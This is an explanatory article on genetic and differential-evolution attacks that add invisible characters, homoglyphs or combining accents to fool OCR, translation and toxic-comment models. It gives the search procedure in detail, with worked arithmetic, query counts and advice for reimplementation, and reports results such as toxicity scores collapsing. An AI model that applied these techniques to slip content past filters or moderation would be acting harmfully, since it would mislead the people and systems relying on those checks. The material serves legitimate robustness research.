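# Black-box genetic algorithms for generating adversarial examples against visual text recognisers

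## What are visual text recognisers, and why were they thought hard to fool with text?

A visual text recogniser is software that converts an image of writing into characters, or into something computed from the writing, such as a translation. People use recognisers to digitise scanned documents, pull figures off receipts and read signs in photographs. Like other machine-learning systems, recognisers can be fooled by adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that the model gets them wrong while a person still reads them correctly.

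A genetic algorithm is one way to find such inputs. It starts from a set of randomly altered candidates, submits each one to the recogniser, keeps those that disrupt the reading most and makes new candidates from them. The method needs only the recogniser's output, so it works on systems whose internals the attacker cannot inspect. Yet in 2021 one research group proposed reading text from an image of it as a defence against attacks on language software, and another reported that the same idea made machine translation robust to noisy text.

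### Systems that read pictures of text

Optical character recognition (OCR) converts an image of text into a string of characters. An OCR system usually has a detector, which finds the lines or words on a page, and a recogniser, which transcribes them one at a time. TrOCR (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2021) is only a recogniser. It resizes a picture of one line of text to 384 by 384 pixels and cuts it into 576 square patches. A neural network, the encoder, converts the patches into vectors (lists of numbers) that represent their content. A second network, the decoder, writes the text one word piece at a time, using both the image and the pieces it has already written.

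TrOCR's decoder started from an existing language model, so it had already learned something about which words tend to follow which. This helps when a letter is smudged, but it also means that a misreading can come out as good English, which is harder to notice.

The team cut 684 million lines of text from two million PDF pages for the first stage of TrOCR's training. The model comes in three sizes, with 62, 334 and 558 million parameters, according to *Vulnerability Analysis of Transformer-based Optical Character Recognition to Adversarial Attacks* (2023). On a benchmark of scanned receipts, the largest version scored 96.6 out of 100 on a combined measure of precision and recall, while Tesseract, an open-source OCR engine, scored 54.6. Researchers still build on TrOCR. For example, *Adapting TrOCR for Printed Tigrinya Text Recognition* (2026) extends it to the Ge'ez script of Ethiopia and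 Eritrea.

Scene text recognition means reading words in photographs, such as those on shop signs. It is harder than reading a clean scan because the text is often blurred, low-resolution or partly blocked by other objects. Li and colleagues trained separate versions of TrOCR for it.

In a rendered-text model, software draws the user's string as an image in a fixed font, and the language model processes that image instead of the character codes. The image is always clean. An attacker working through the model's normal input controls the string but cannot directly control the pixels.

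Vision-language models take images and text as input and produce text, and many now perform OCR among other tasks. A user can give one a photograph of a whole page and ask for a transcription. TrOCR cannot do this as it stands because it accepts only cropped images of a single line. *Extending TrOCR for Text Localization-Free OCR of Full-Page Scanned Receipt Images* (2022) reports that the model performs poorly when simply fine-tuned on whole receipts.

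### What the attacker can learn from the system

Adversarial examples are easiest to find with full access to the model, because the attacker can use its weights to compute gradients, which show how the error would change if each pixel became slightly lighter or darker. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit an input and see the output. Each submission counts as one query.

Black-box systems differ in how much information they return. A classifier of abusive comments might return a confidence score, such as 96.8% toxic. If a small change to the comment lowers the score to 90%, the attacker knows the change helped, even though the label is still "toxic". If a classifier returns only the label, most small changes appear to do nothing. OCR software and translators often return only the text, without confidence scores, which is called string-only access.

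A search needs a number to compare candidates by, but a recogniser outputs a string. The usual solution is edit distance (also called Levenshtein distance), the fewest single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another. If a recogniser reads "form" as "farm", the distance is 1. OCR researchers also use edit distance to measure accuracy. *Impact of Ground Truth Quality on Handwriting Recognition* (2023), for example, divides the number of such errors by the length of the correct text to get a character error rate.

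### One picture, many encodings

Computers store text as numbers. The Unicode Standard gives each character a number called a code point, written as "U+" followed by hexadecimal digits. Version 18.0, the latest, covers 172,808 characters, according to the Unicode Consortium's announcement (2026). To display text, rendering software looks up each character's shape in a font and draws it.

The standard deliberately keeps characters and shapes apart. The Unicode Consortium's *General Structure*, the chapter that sets out the design principles, specifies that letters from different scripts are different characters even when they look alike, and it leaves the shapes to the makers of fonts. As a result, many different sequences of code points can produce the same picture. Here are four ways to store the word "café", all of which look the same in common fonts:

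| Version | Code points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary spelling | U+0063 U+0061 U+0066 U+00E9 |
| With a zero-width space after the "a" | U+0063 U+0061 U+200B U+0066 U+00E9 |
| With a Cyrillic "а" | U+0063 U+0430 U+0066 U+00E9 |
| With "e" and a separate accent | U+0063 U+0061 U+0066 U+0065 U+0301 |

The zero-width space is a character that takes up no room on the screen. *Fall of Giants* (Pajola and Conti, 2021) identified 24 such characters that an attacker could use against language software. Criminals were already using zero-width characters in 2018, when a security firm found phishing emails that got malicious links past Microsoft's filters by putting these characters in the middle of the addresses.

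The Cyrillic "а" is a look-alike letter, or homoglyph. The last row uses a combining mark, a character that the software draws on top of the character before it. According to UnicodeFYI's *Combining Character* page, é can be one code point or an "e" followed by a combining acute accent, and both look the same. Unicode has a standard conversion, called normalisation, that merges these two spellings, but it does not change the Cyrillic letter or the zero-width space.

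A person reading "café" sees the shapes of the letters, but a conventional language model receives the word as numbers. A program called a tokeniser first cuts the text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary. If it can't match part of the text, it uses smaller fragments or inserts a placeholder for unknown text. Even a slight misspelling can cause this. *Robust Open-Vocabulary Translation from Visual Text Representations* (Salesky, Etter and Post, 2021) gives the example of "language", which its tokeniser keeps whole, and "langauge", which it breaks into "la", "ng", "au" and "ge".

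### Breaking text models with invisible changes

In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) developed a general attack that exploits the difference between how text is encoded and how it is displayed. The attacker could insert an invisible character, replace a letter with a homoglyph, or insert a letter followed by a backspace, which removes the letter from the display but not from the data. The attacker could also use control characters meant for mixing Hebrew or Arabic with English to make the stored order of letters differ from the displayed order. The perturbation budget, the maximum number of these changes to one input, ranged from zero to five.

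Differential evolution selected which characters to insert and where. This is an evolutionary search that makes new candidates by adding the scaled difference of two candidates to a third. For translation, the search looked for insertions that maximised the edit distance between the output and the translation of the clean sentence. The search was small, with 32 candidates and at most ten rounds, and each attack on a sentence took about seven minutes.

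In one of their examples, Facebook's English-to-French model translated "And I think about my father" correctly and scored the maximum 100 on BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human reference. With a single invisible character after the "a" of "about", BLEU fell to 19.3 and the French contained "un bout de course", presumably because the tokeniser had split off "bout", a French word for "end". With two invisible characters, one of them between "fat" and "her", the output was about "ma masse adipeuse" (my fatty tissue). With five, the output repeated "Et" dozens of times in a row and scored 0.9. Later work on accents uses chrF instead of BLEU, which also scores translation quality from 0 to 100 but compares short runs of characters.

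The team attacked eight models across five tasks, including commercial services from Google and Microsoft. Homoglyphs, reorderings and deletions cut the performance of IBM's toxic-comment classifier by up to 75%. The toxicity rating of the sentence "You are a coward and a fool" fell from 96.8% to 8.2% after the attacker added five letters and five backspaces. Attempts to force a particular label succeeded up to 90.2% of the time on a model that tags names in text, and up to 79.2% on one that classifies emotions.

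The most telling result for black-box attacks in general came from a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The team tried to force each of the three answers in turn. They succeeded up to 80.0% of the time with access to the model's confidence scores, and up to 79.6% with only the label. These rates include cases where the target was the answer the model would have given anyway, which is true of one target in three. Hiding the confidence scores therefore gave almost no protection on this task at the full budget.

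Invisible characters had no effect on the classifiers of toxic comments, names and emotions, most likely because the tokenisers drop them or because the training data already contained some. The tests on Google Translate and Microsoft's translator covered only 20 sentences with three rounds of search, because of cost, though examples made for one service also worked on the other. With so few rounds, an attacker who searched for longer would probably do better than these figures suggest.

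Other researchers soon reused the method. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022) applied it to systems that check claims against evidence, and found that the search often altered the words a claim depended on, such as names and main verbs. Invisible characters are still a problem. Attackers can use variation selectors, another kind of invisible character, against AI applications, so the release of Unicode 18.0 in September 2026 came with advice to make improper uses of them visible in text.

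### Reading the picture as a defence

Developers can block each of these tricks separately, for instance by stripping out invisible characters or replacing each look-alike with its common counterpart. Stripping is easy, but replacing look-alikes requires a map from each one to its counterpart, and Boucher and colleagues thought writing that map would be daunting given the size of Unicode.

They therefore proposed a single, general defence that draws the text as an image, reads the image back with OCR, and gives the result to the original model. A developer can add this step to an existing model without retraining it.

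The reasoning behind this belief is sound for strings that look identical. The system's answer to a string t is g(v(t)), where v(t) is the picture that t produces and g is everything that happens after the text becomes a picture. If an attacker finds another string t′ that looks identical, then v(t′) = v(t), so g(v(t′)) = g(v(t)), whatever characters t′ contains. All four versions of "café" must therefore get the same answer.

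The team tested the idea on the 500 adversarial examples they had made with each technique for the French translator. A program first carried out the reorderings and deletions, as a screen would. It then drew each sentence in the Unifont font, and a copy of Tesseract tuned to that font read the image back. The defence stopped every attack that used invisible characters, reorderings or deletions, and most that used homoglyphs. It also lowered BLEU on clean text by 6.2%, because OCR sometimes misreads unaltered text.

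The homoglyphs that got through must have differed slightly from the letters they replaced, because Tesseract could not have told apart two letters with exactly the same pixels. A difference of a few pixels was therefore enough to cause some errors. The test was also gentle, since the team had made its examples to fool only the translator. A determined attacker would rerun the search with the OCR step included, but the paper does not report such an experiment.

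### Translating from pictures of text

Salesky and colleagues turned to pictures for a different reason, which was to translate messy text better. They noticed that people cope well with jumbled letters and with "l33tspeak", in which digits stand in for letters. One reason might be that people read visually. So they built a rendered-text translation model, which draws the sentence as a long greyscale strip, slides a window along it to cut overlapping slices, and passes each slice through a small image network. The resulting vectors replace the vocabulary pieces in an otherwise standard translator.

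On clean text, the visual model performed roughly as well as conventional ones. The team trained it to translate seven languages into English, using about 200,000 sentences from TED talks for each language. It scored higher than the text model on German (35.1 BLEU to 33.6) and between 0.4 and 1.3 points lower on the other six. With millions of training sentences, it scored higher on Chinese and slightly lower on German.

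The robustness tests are the reason the paper matters here. The team corrupted the source sentences in several ways, with increasing frequency. These are the BLEU scores on clean text and with the noise in every word that could take it:

| Noise | Text model, clean → noisy | Rendered-text model, clean → noisy |
|---|---|---|
| Russian with Latin look-alikes | 25.4 → 1.6 | 25.0 → 22.0 |
| Arabic with vowel marks added | 32.1 → 1.7 | 31.6 → 25.2 |
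| German with neighbouring letters swapped | 33.6 → 1.9 | 35.1 → 25.9 |
| German with l33tspeak digits | 33.6 → 0.7 | 35.1 → 1.2 |

The advantage is very large for the first three kinds of noise, and it seems to come from the images themselves. With swaps in half the words, the German model scored 29.4 using images but 10.8 when the team applied the overlapping windows to characters instead. The ordinary text model scored 13.1. Adding a spellchecker raised the text model's score by more than 20 points on French swaps but barely helped with Russian look-alikes or Arabic marks.

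The last row of the table shows that both models collapse when the noise substantially changes the shapes on the page, as when a "4" replaces an "a". Arabic vowel marks hurt the visual model less, but they still have an effect, even though they add only 1% to 5% to the pixels. The body of the paper puts the loss at no more than 4 points, but the appendix figures give 6.4, which is still far less than the 30 points the text model lost.

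Gains on naturally messy text were much smaller. On Reddit comments, the rendered-text model scored 2.2 points higher than the model that used vocabulary pieces for German and 0.9 higher for Japanese, but 0.1 lower for French.

The team also applied its noise without looking at how the model responded. It corrupted either every word that could take the noise, as in the table, or a random share of the words. This measures the average damage a corruption does. An attacker can try hundreds of corruptions and keep the worst, and a model that does well on average may still have a few very bad cases. Salesky and colleagues were studying typos and had no particular reason to look for those cases. Still, in 2021 their results and the OCR defence both suggested that a model working from the picture was largely safe from tricks with the encoding.

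### The gap that combining marks leave

The argument for the OCR defence covers only strings that render to the same image as the original. The combining accent in the "café" table met that condition because it only rebuilt a letter already there. Placing the same accent, U+0301, after the "c" gives "ćafé". This changes the pixels as well as the encoding, so v(t′) no longer equals v(t) and the guarantee no longer applies. Most readers would take the mark for a speck of dirt or an odd spelling and read on. Rendering makes a zero-width space disappear, but it draws the accent, which therefore reaches the recogniser.

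*When Vision Fails* (Boucher, Blessing and colleagues, 2023) counts 256 of these marks in Unicode. Software will generally try to draw them on any letter, including letters that carry no accent in any language. The attacker still has to pick marks from a list and decide where each one goes, rather than setting pixels freely. Differential evolution had already handled much the same problem for invisible characters, and *When Vision Fails* used it to attack both TrOCR and the translator built by Salesky and colleagues.

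## How does an evolutionary search find a misread input from outputs alone?

An attacker who wants a recogniser to misread a sentence must decide which accents to add and which letters to put them on. There are too many combinations to try, and the recogniser's output doesn't show which untried combination would cause a worse misreading. An evolutionary search therefore builds new attempts from ones it has already tested.

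### Population, fitness, variation and selection

A candidate is one complete way of altering the input, such as "put a tilde on the fifth letter and a dot under the twelfth". The population is the set of candidates that the program holds at any moment. To score a candidate, the program applies it to the sentence, submits the altered sentence to the model and computes a number, called the candidate's fitness, from the output. Each new fitness value requires one query.

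The program then makes new candidates by altering or combining old ones (variation) and decides which to keep (selection). One round of both is a generation. The search ends after a fixed number of generations, or earlier if a candidate degrades the recogniser's output enough.

In *When Vision Fails*, Boucher and colleagues measure fitness by how well the model still performs its task, and their search minimises it. The best candidate for the attacker therefore has the lowest fitness, although the word suggests that higher is better.

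This procedure doesn't require the model's weights, or even that small changes to the input have small effects on the output. That makes it useful where gradients are unavailable or hard to use. *Analyzing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in Pixel Space* (2021), for example, uses an evolutionary search to change a single pixel in either the foreground or the background of a picture, because gradients are harder to use when part of the image can't be changed. The drawback is the number of queries. According to the documentation of SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, its evolutionary routine often needs more evaluations than gradient-based methods.

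### Genetic algorithms and differential evolution

In a classical genetic algorithm, each candidate is a string of symbols, often zeros and ones. The program picks pairs of parents, usually favouring fitter candidates, and crosses them over by joining part of one string to part of the other. It then mutates the child by changing each symbol with a small probability. If each candidate places five accents in a sentence, a child might take two accents from one parent and three from the other. Mutation might then replace one of the five with a random accent elsewhere in the sentence.

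Differential evolution, which Rainer Storn and Kenneth Price published in 1997, works on lists of numbers and produces its changes by arithmetic. The program goes through the population one member at a time. For each member, the parent, it picks three others at random, a, b and c, and computes

v = a + F × (b − c)

where F is a setting called the differential weight. It then builds a trial candidate by taking each entry from v with probability CR (the crossover probability) and from the parent otherwise. One randomly chosen entry always comes from v, so that the trial is not just a copy of the parent. Finally, the program compares the trial with that one parent and keeps the better of the two.

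Subtracting c from b makes the size of the changes depend on how spread out the population is. At first the members are scattered, so b − c is usually large and the trials land far from a. If selection brings the members closer together, the differences shrink and the search makes finer adjustments. In a genetic algorithm, by contrast, someone has to choose the size and frequency of the mutations in advance.

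Each trial competes only with its own parent, so a worse candidate never replaces a better one, and the program cannot lose the best candidate it has found. The comparison depends only on which of the two fitness values is lower, so a trial that lowers the fitness by 0.001 replaces its parent just as one that lowers it by 50 does. An attack on a recogniser can therefore use a crude fitness function, as long as it puts candidates in roughly the right order.

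Boucher and colleagues call differential evolution a genetic optimisation algorithm. Strictly, genetic algorithms and differential evolution are two kinds of evolutionary search, but this group's papers use "genetic" for both.

### From single pixels to accents

The best-known early use of differential evolution against neural networks is the one-pixel attack, which searches for a single pixel whose change in colour makes an image classifier mislabel the picture. Each candidate consists of five numbers, for the pixel's two coordinates and its red, green and blue values. *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution* (2018) ran a pixel search on 32-by-32-pixel pictures with 400 candidates and up to 100 generations, which allows up to 40,400 queries per picture. *A Game Theoretical vulnerability analysis of Adversarial Attack* (2022) applied the one-pixel attack to CAPTCHAs,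 the pictures of text that websites use to tell people from programs. It generated 20,000 four-character CAPTCHAs.

In 2018 Moustafa Alzantot and colleagues published GenAttack, a genetic algorithm for attacking image classifiers, and also used a genetic algorithm to mislead sentiment classifiers by replacing words. In *Bad Characters*, Boucher and colleagues note that the sentiment attack needed no gradients, but that all such attacks on text made visible changes. Their invisible characters avoided this, and *When Vision Fails* used the same kind of search to place accents.

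### How the search places accents

The attacker gives the program a sentence, the correct output, access to the model, a perturbation budget and a list of marks. Boucher and colleagues used budgets from zero to five. Their list contained the 73 of Unicode's 256 combining marks that the font Arial Unicode MS supports (U+0300 to U+0346, U+0360 and U+0361). Software typically shows a placeholder for a character that the font lacks, and a row of placeholders would be much more conspicuous than an accent.

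A candidate is a list of pairs, one for each mark in the budget. Each pair holds a mark's index in the list of marks and a position in the sentence, so a budget of five means ten numbers. The numbers are decimals because differential evolution adds, subtracts and scales them, and the program rounds each position before using it. A position of 6 puts the mark after the sixth character, and the mark appears on that character.

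The program leaves out any mark whose position rounds to less than zero, so a list of fixed length can represent any number of marks up to the budget. The program draws the first positions uniformly between −1 and the length of the sentence, so with 40 characters only about one pair in 80 begins unused. The fitness function also doesn't reward using fewer marks. An attack with a budget of five will therefore probably contain four or five marks, even on a sentence where one would have been enough.

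With the settings in the paper, the search runs as follows:

1. Create 32 random candidates. Add each candidate's marks to the sentence, have the model process the rendered image, and compute the fitness from the output.
2. Take the first candidate as the parent. Pick three other candidates at random and compute a + F × (b − c), with F somewhere between 0.5 and 1.
3. Build the trial. Each pair comes from the new numbers with probability 0.7 and from the parent otherwise, except that one randomly chosen pair always comes from the new numbers.
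4. Add the trial's marks to the sentence and compute its fitness. If it is lower than the parent's, the trial takes the parent's place.
5. Do the same for the other 31 candidates, which completes one generation. After ten generations, return the sentence altered by the candidate with the lowest fitness.

At least one circulating text of the June 2023 preprint has b − b in the formula instead of b − c. This is almost certainly a slip, since the listing picks a member c that the printed formula never uses. With b − b, the difference is always zero, so every new pair is a copy of one already in the population, and the program can only reshuffle the marks and positions it drew at the start. The same text also returns the candidate with the highest fitness, which is the worst one because the search is for the lowest value. A reimplementation should use b − c and return the candidate with the lowest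 fitness.

### One step by hand

Take the sentence "The train to Oxford leaves at nine today", which has 40 characters, with a budget of two marks and F = 0.6. Each candidate then has four numbers. Suppose that the program has picked these three members of the population:

| | First mark | First position | Second mark | Second position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 4.2 | 33 | −0.7 |
| b | 52 | 9.0 | 20 | 6.1 |
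| c | 32 | 6.5 | 45 | 6.1 |
| b − c | 20 | 2.5 | −25 | 0 |
| 0.6 × (b − c) | 12 | 1.5 | −15 | 0 |
| a + 0.6 × (b − c) | 22 | 5.7 | 18 | −0.7 |

The first position, 5.7, rounds to 6, so mark 22 goes after the sixth character, the "r" of "train". If the 73 marks are numbered from zero, mark 22 is U+0316, a small grave accent below the letter. The second position rounds to −1, so mark 18 is not used.

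Crossover then combines the new numbers, (22, 5.7, 18, −0.7), with the parent, say (61, 18.4, 7, 30.2), to form the trial. One of the trial's two pairs must come from the new numbers, and the other does so with probability 0.7. The trial therefore matches the new numbers 70% of the time. Otherwise it keeps one of the parent's pairs, as in (22, 5.7, 7, 30.2), which adds mark 7, a dot above, at position 30.

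In the clean sentence, position 30 comes just after the space that follows "at". But the program inserts the marks one after another, and the accent under the "r" has already shifted every later character by one position. The dot therefore lands on the "t" of "at". If the two pairs were in the opposite order, the dot would go over the space.

Suppose the trial has only the accent, so that the sentence begins "The tr̖ain", and the recogniser returns "The tiain to Oxford leaves at nine today". This output is one edit away from the clean sentence. If the recogniser read the parent's version perfectly, the parent's edit distance is 0. The search minimises fitness, which is the negative of the edit distance. The trial's −1 is lower than the parent's 0, so the trial replaces the parent and its accent can pass into later candidates.

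The arithmetic makes more sense for positions than for marks. *AICAttack* (2024), an attack on image-captioning software, argues that differential evolution suits discrete variables partly because it needs no derivatives. The method will run on mark numbers, but those numbers are only labels. In the example, mark 10 is a ring above the letter, mark 52 is a tilde through it and mark 32 is a minus sign below it. Adding 12, part of the difference between 52 and 32, to 10 gives mark 22, a grave accent below the letter, which has no useful relation to the other three. Unicode groups some similar marks together, but a step of 12 through the list is not much better than a random draw.

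The benefit is doubtful even for positions, because a letter the model easily misreads may sit next to one it reads reliably. Much of the progress probably comes from keeping pairs that worked and combining them with others, as a classical genetic algorithm does. So "genetic" may describe the search better here than the formula suggests.

A working program also needs some rules that the printed listing omits. It must convert the mark number to a whole number, as it does the position. It must also handle values outside the permitted range, such as mark 95 in a list of 73 or position 52 in a sentence of 40 characters. It could move them to the nearest permitted value or draw new ones. This choice affects how often marks land at the edges of the sentence, so two implementations could behave somewhat differently with the same settings.

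### Measuring the damage

For a classifier, *When Vision Fails* measures fitness by the score the model gives to the class the attacker wants to suppress, normally the correct one. If the sentence is an insult, the search looks for changes that lower its toxicity score.

Other attacks on classifiers define the fitness differently. *Black-box Adversarial Sample Generation Based on Differential Evolution* (2020) subtracts the highest score among the wrong classes from the score of the correct class. The result falls below zero exactly when a wrong class overtakes the correct one, so the attacker knows when to stop. *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution* also counts the size of the alteration, with a weight of 0.75 against 0.25 for the score of the true class. Putting more weight on the score made the alterations drastically larger. *When Vision Fails* has no term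 for size and limits the visible change only through the number of marks, so a faint dot counts the same as a long stroke through a letter.

A recogniser or a translator returns a sequence, so there is no single class to suppress. The fitness is then the similarity between the output and a reference, usually the correct output. Boucher and colleagues chose a measure to suit each target:

| Target | Output the attacker uses | Fitness, which the search minimises |
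|---|---|---|
| TrOCR alone | Transcription | Negative edit distance |
| TrOCR followed by an English-to-French translator | Translation | chrF against a reference translation |
| Rendered-text translator, German to English | Translation | chrF against a reference translation |
| TrOCR followed by IBM's toxic-comment classifier | Class score | Score of the class to suppress |

They also attacked a question-answering model built on CANINE, a Google system that works from character codes rather than pictures. The fitness score for this attack was F1, which combines precision and recall to measure how much the model's answer overlaps with the correct one.

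Only the toxic-comment attack needed scores. The others used the returned text, so an attacker who sees only that text could run them unchanged. *AICAttack* works similarly for captions, using the BLEU score of the caption that the model returns. TextAttack, an open-source library of attacks on language models, separates the search from the fitness. Its version of the *Bad Characters* attack uses one search routine with a choice of goals, including raising the edit distance, lowering BLEU and changing class scores. The goal does not have to involve accuracy. In *Bad Characters*, Boucher and colleagues also looked for inputs that waste computing time, and made models at least twice as slow.

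An attacker needs the correct output to measure how similar the system's output is to it. With OCR, the attacker already has the correct output because they wrote the sentence. With translation, *When Vision Fails* used reference translations from standard test sets. An attacker without a reference translation can submit the clean sentence once and use the system's translation instead, as *Bad Characters* did.

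The chrF score measures how similar a translation is to a reference, so a correct translation in different words also gets a low score. The search can therefore make some progress by provoking a paraphrase, and a fall of a few points does not prove that the translator made a mistake. A fall of 30 points is much harder to explain by paraphrase, especially if the translation of the clean sentence was close to the reference.

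The edit distance for TrOCR can also overstate how many letters it misread, because Boucher and colleagues compared its output with the altered sentence, accents included. If TrOCR reads every letter correctly but omits five accents, the edit distance is 5. Misread letters still add to the total, so the fitness function still favours damaging candidates, but it also rewards adding harmless marks. The team also plotted the distance to the clean sentence, which better indicates how many letters were wrong.

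### When the system returns only a string

With string-only access, the algorithm's steps stay the same, but the fitness changes less often. Suppose an accent reduces a recogniser's confidence in the right letter from 99% to 60%. A search that could use the confidence would keep that accent and look for another to add to it. If the system returns only the transcription, it still returns the right letter and the edit distance doesn't change, so the trial ties with its parent. The algorithm replaces a parent only when the trial's fitness is strictly lower, so it discards the nearly successful accent along with the useless ones.

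Edit distance takes only whole-number values, so ties are common. The search could favour a trial whenever it ties with its parent. This would let the population move among equally good candidates until one caused an error, but the search still could not distinguish a mark that nearly causes an error from a harmless one.

A string carries more information than a single label, because a 40-character transcription can be wrong in one place or in ten. If one candidate causes an error at the start of the sentence and another causes one at the end, crossover can combine both sets of marks in a single trial. The errors may not add up, however, because TrOCR chooses each word piece partly from the pieces it has already written. One misread letter can therefore change what follows, and a single mark can sometimes raise the edit distance by several edits.

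A few wrong characters may not be much use to the attacker. In *Towards Irreversible Attack*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2025) agree that a scene text recogniser's output is rich in information, but point out that existing attacks usually changed only a few characters, which a dictionary or language model could easily correct. Their attack, the latest of these evolutionary methods, evolves several populations together. To make the output hard to correct, the fitness function should keep rewarding errors after the first one, as edit distance does and a simple right-or-wrong test does not.

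### How many queries does this take?

A sentence of 40 characters has 41 places for a mark, counting the one before the first letter. With 73 marks to choose from, there are 73 × 41 = 2,993 ways to insert one mark. Ignoring order, there are about 2 × 10¹⁵ ways to insert five. Testing all of them at a thousand queries a second would take more than 60,000 years.

The search tests very few of these. With a population of 32, the program needs 32 queries at the start and 32 in each of ten generations, or 352 in total, if it stores each parent's fitness. The listing as written instead recomputes the parent's fitness for every comparison and the whole population's fitness at the end, which would take 672 queries. The repeated queries are unnecessary if the model always gives the same output for the same input.

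The population may not have been 32, though. According to SciPy's documentation, the routine multiplies the `popsize` setting by the number of values in a candidate to get the actual population. A candidate with five marks has ten values, so a setting of 32 would give 320 members and as many as 3,520 queries over ten generations.

| How the program works | Most queries at budget one | Most queries at budget five |
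|---|---|---|
| 32 candidates, with stored fitness values | 352 | 352 |
| 32 candidates, with the fitness recomputed as in the listing | 672 | 672 |
| 32 candidates for each value, as in SciPy | 704 | 3,520 |

Several details suggest that the team used SciPy. The paper gives a crossover probability of 0.7 and a differential weight "dithering from 0.5 to 1". These are SciPy's defaults, and "dithering" is its term for drawing a new weight in each generation. SciPy 1.7.0, released in 2021, already had these defaults, and Ecosyste.ms' *Diacritics*, a catalogue entry for the team's code, dates the repository to November of that year. TextAttack's version of the earlier attack also uses SciPy's routine.

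The evidence is not conclusive, because other programmers can choose the same values and the paper describes 32 as the population size. Its formula also starts from a random member a, whereas SciPy's default starts from the best member found so far. The team may have written its own routine or changed the setting, or the listing may simplify the code. Still, 3,520 seems the likelier maximum at budget five.

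The difference matters when comparing budgets. If 32 is a multiplier, the search with five marks had five times as many queries as the search with one. Some of the extra damage at higher budgets would then come from the longer search, not from the extra marks. Giving every budget the same number of queries would separate the two effects.

Whether 32 was the population size or a multiplier also affects how many queries the attack needs. Boucher and colleagues made 500 adversarial examples for each budget in each experiment. For budgets one to five, that comes to at most 880,000 queries against each target if the population had 32 members, or about 5.3 million if 32 was a multiplier. Both are feasible on the team's cluster of graphics processors, and all its attacks ran on local copies of the models. Someone attacking an online translator would have to send up to 3,520 versions of a sentence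 to get one adversarial example. At 45 characters per version, that is about 158,000 characters, which could be expensive or reach a usage limit.

These figures are maximums, and an attack with SciPy's default settings could end much sooner. The routine stops when the fitness values in the population are nearly equal, which is meant to indicate that the search has converged. With string-only access, the values can also be equal because no candidate has changed the transcription. The search would then stop early on the sentences that most needed a longer one. If the team kept the default setting, its results could understate the damage an attacker would do by searching for longer.

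For a single mark, the attacker doesn't need evolution. Trying all 2,993 possibilities takes fewer queries than SciPy's routine may use at a budget of five, and is certain to find the most damaging one. With two marks there are about 4.5 million combinations, and with five the search can test fewer than two in every trillion. A search that covers so little can succeed only if damaging combinations are fairly common, or if mildly damaging ones lead to worse ones. In the first case, the random candidates at the start are enough to find one, so finding an adversarial example does not by itself show that evolution was necessary.

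## How badly do a few added accents damage OCR and rendered-text models?

Boucher and colleagues tested a toxic-comment classifier that worked from TrOCR's transcriptions. Adding five accents to each comment cut its accuracy from 87.6% to 31.8%. Five accents per sentence also cut the scores of two translation models by more than half, even though one of them works directly from the image. The models date from 2019 to 2022, so these figures don't describe the systems people use today.

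An ACM workshop published *When Vision Fails* in October 2025, but the figures below come from its 2023 preprint.

### Five tests with up to five marks

The team ran its search against five systems, making 500 adversarial examples for each system at every budget from zero to five marks. A budget of zero leaves the text unaltered and serves as the baseline. When a test needed an image, the program rendered the text in Arial Unicode MS.

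| System | Source of the text | Measure | Clean text | Five marks | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrOCR | CoLA | Edit distance from the marked text | 0 | 12 | – |
| TrOCR, then Facebook's English-to-French translator | WMT14 | chrF | 60.9 | 24.2 | 60.3% |
| TrOCR, then IBM's toxic-comment classifier | Wikipedia Detox | Correct labels | 87.6% | 31.8% | 63.7% |
| Rendered-text translator, German to English | WMT20 | chrF | 57.9 | 24.5 | 57.7% |
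| Question answering with CANINE | SQuAD | F1 | 67.6 | 5.0 | 92.6% |

CoLA is a collection of example sentences from linguistics. The team used only the grammatical ones, as a sample of short English text. The two WMT sets come from a yearly translation competition. Wikipedia Detox contains comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages that people rated for toxicity. SQuAD contains questions about Wikipedia passages.

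Performance got worse in all five tests as the budget rose, and the falls are too large to be due to chance. For example, the classifier's accuracy on 500 comments fell by 56 percentage points, while the sampling error is about four points either way.

The relative falls are a poor guide to which system is weakest, because the measures differ in their lowest likely score. chrF seldom gets close to zero, since even a translation unrelated to the reference shares some short runs of letters with it. A classifier with two labels can be right half the time by guessing at random. F1 is zero whenever the model's answer shares no words with the correct one. CANINE's fall of 92.6% therefore doesn't by itself show that it handles accents worse than the translators do.

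### What TrOCR makes of an accent

TrOCR transcribed the unaltered sentences almost perfectly, with an average edit distance of about 0. With five added accents, the average rose to 12. A model that made no mistake except leaving out the five accents would score 5, because the team compared the output with the accented sentence.

A reader that reproduced every accent could score even higher. Suppose the marked sentence contains a "c" followed by a combining acute accent, and the reader writes "ć" as a single code point. The two look the same, but they are two edits apart: one to replace the letter and one to account for the separate accent. Normalising both strings first would prevent this, but the paper doesn't mention doing so. Here is how three imaginary readers that never mistake a letter would score on a sentence with five marks, compared with TrOCR:

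| Reader | Distance from the marked sentence | Distance from the clean sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores every accent | 5 | 0 |
| Writes every accent as a separate mark | 0 | 5 |
| Writes every accented letter as one code point | 10 | 5 |
| TrOCR (average) | 12 | At least 7 |

The "at least 7" follows from a general property of edit distance, the triangle inequality. Write d for the distance, o for TrOCR's output, m for the marked sentence and c for the clean one. Then

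d(o, c) ≥ d(o, m) − d(m, c)

The marked sentence differs from the clean one by at most five insertions, so the output is on average at least 12 − 5 = 7 edits from the clean sentence.

Boucher and colleagues found that both distances grew with the budget, and concluded that TrOCR neither removes the marks nor recognises them as accents. The growth alone would not show this, because a model that ignored some accents and reproduced others would produce the same pattern. With five marks, however, such a model could score at most 10. TrOCR averaged 12, so it must also have got letters wrong.

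The number of errors is harder to determine. If TrOCR left out all the accents, its transcriptions had about seven wrong characters each. If it reproduced all five as ready-made letters such as "ć", two further errors would be enough to reach 12. The number is probably much closer to seven, because Unicode has ready-made characters for only some combinations of letter and mark, and the search chose from 73 marks, many of them rare. In a sentence of 40 characters, seven errors would be a character error rate of 17.5%, which could easily affect half the words.

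If five marks cause seven errors, some of them must cause more than one. A stroke through a letter can make it look like two narrow letters. The search can also put a mark on a space, where a low line looks like an underscore and may make two words look like one. An error early in the sentence can also lead TrOCR to misread a later word that has no accent.

The figure of 12 is also an average, so most transcriptions may have had a moderate number of errors, or TrOCR may have read many sentences fairly well and produced nonsense for the rest. The difference matters to someone relying on the software, because nonsense is easier to notice than a moderate number of errors.

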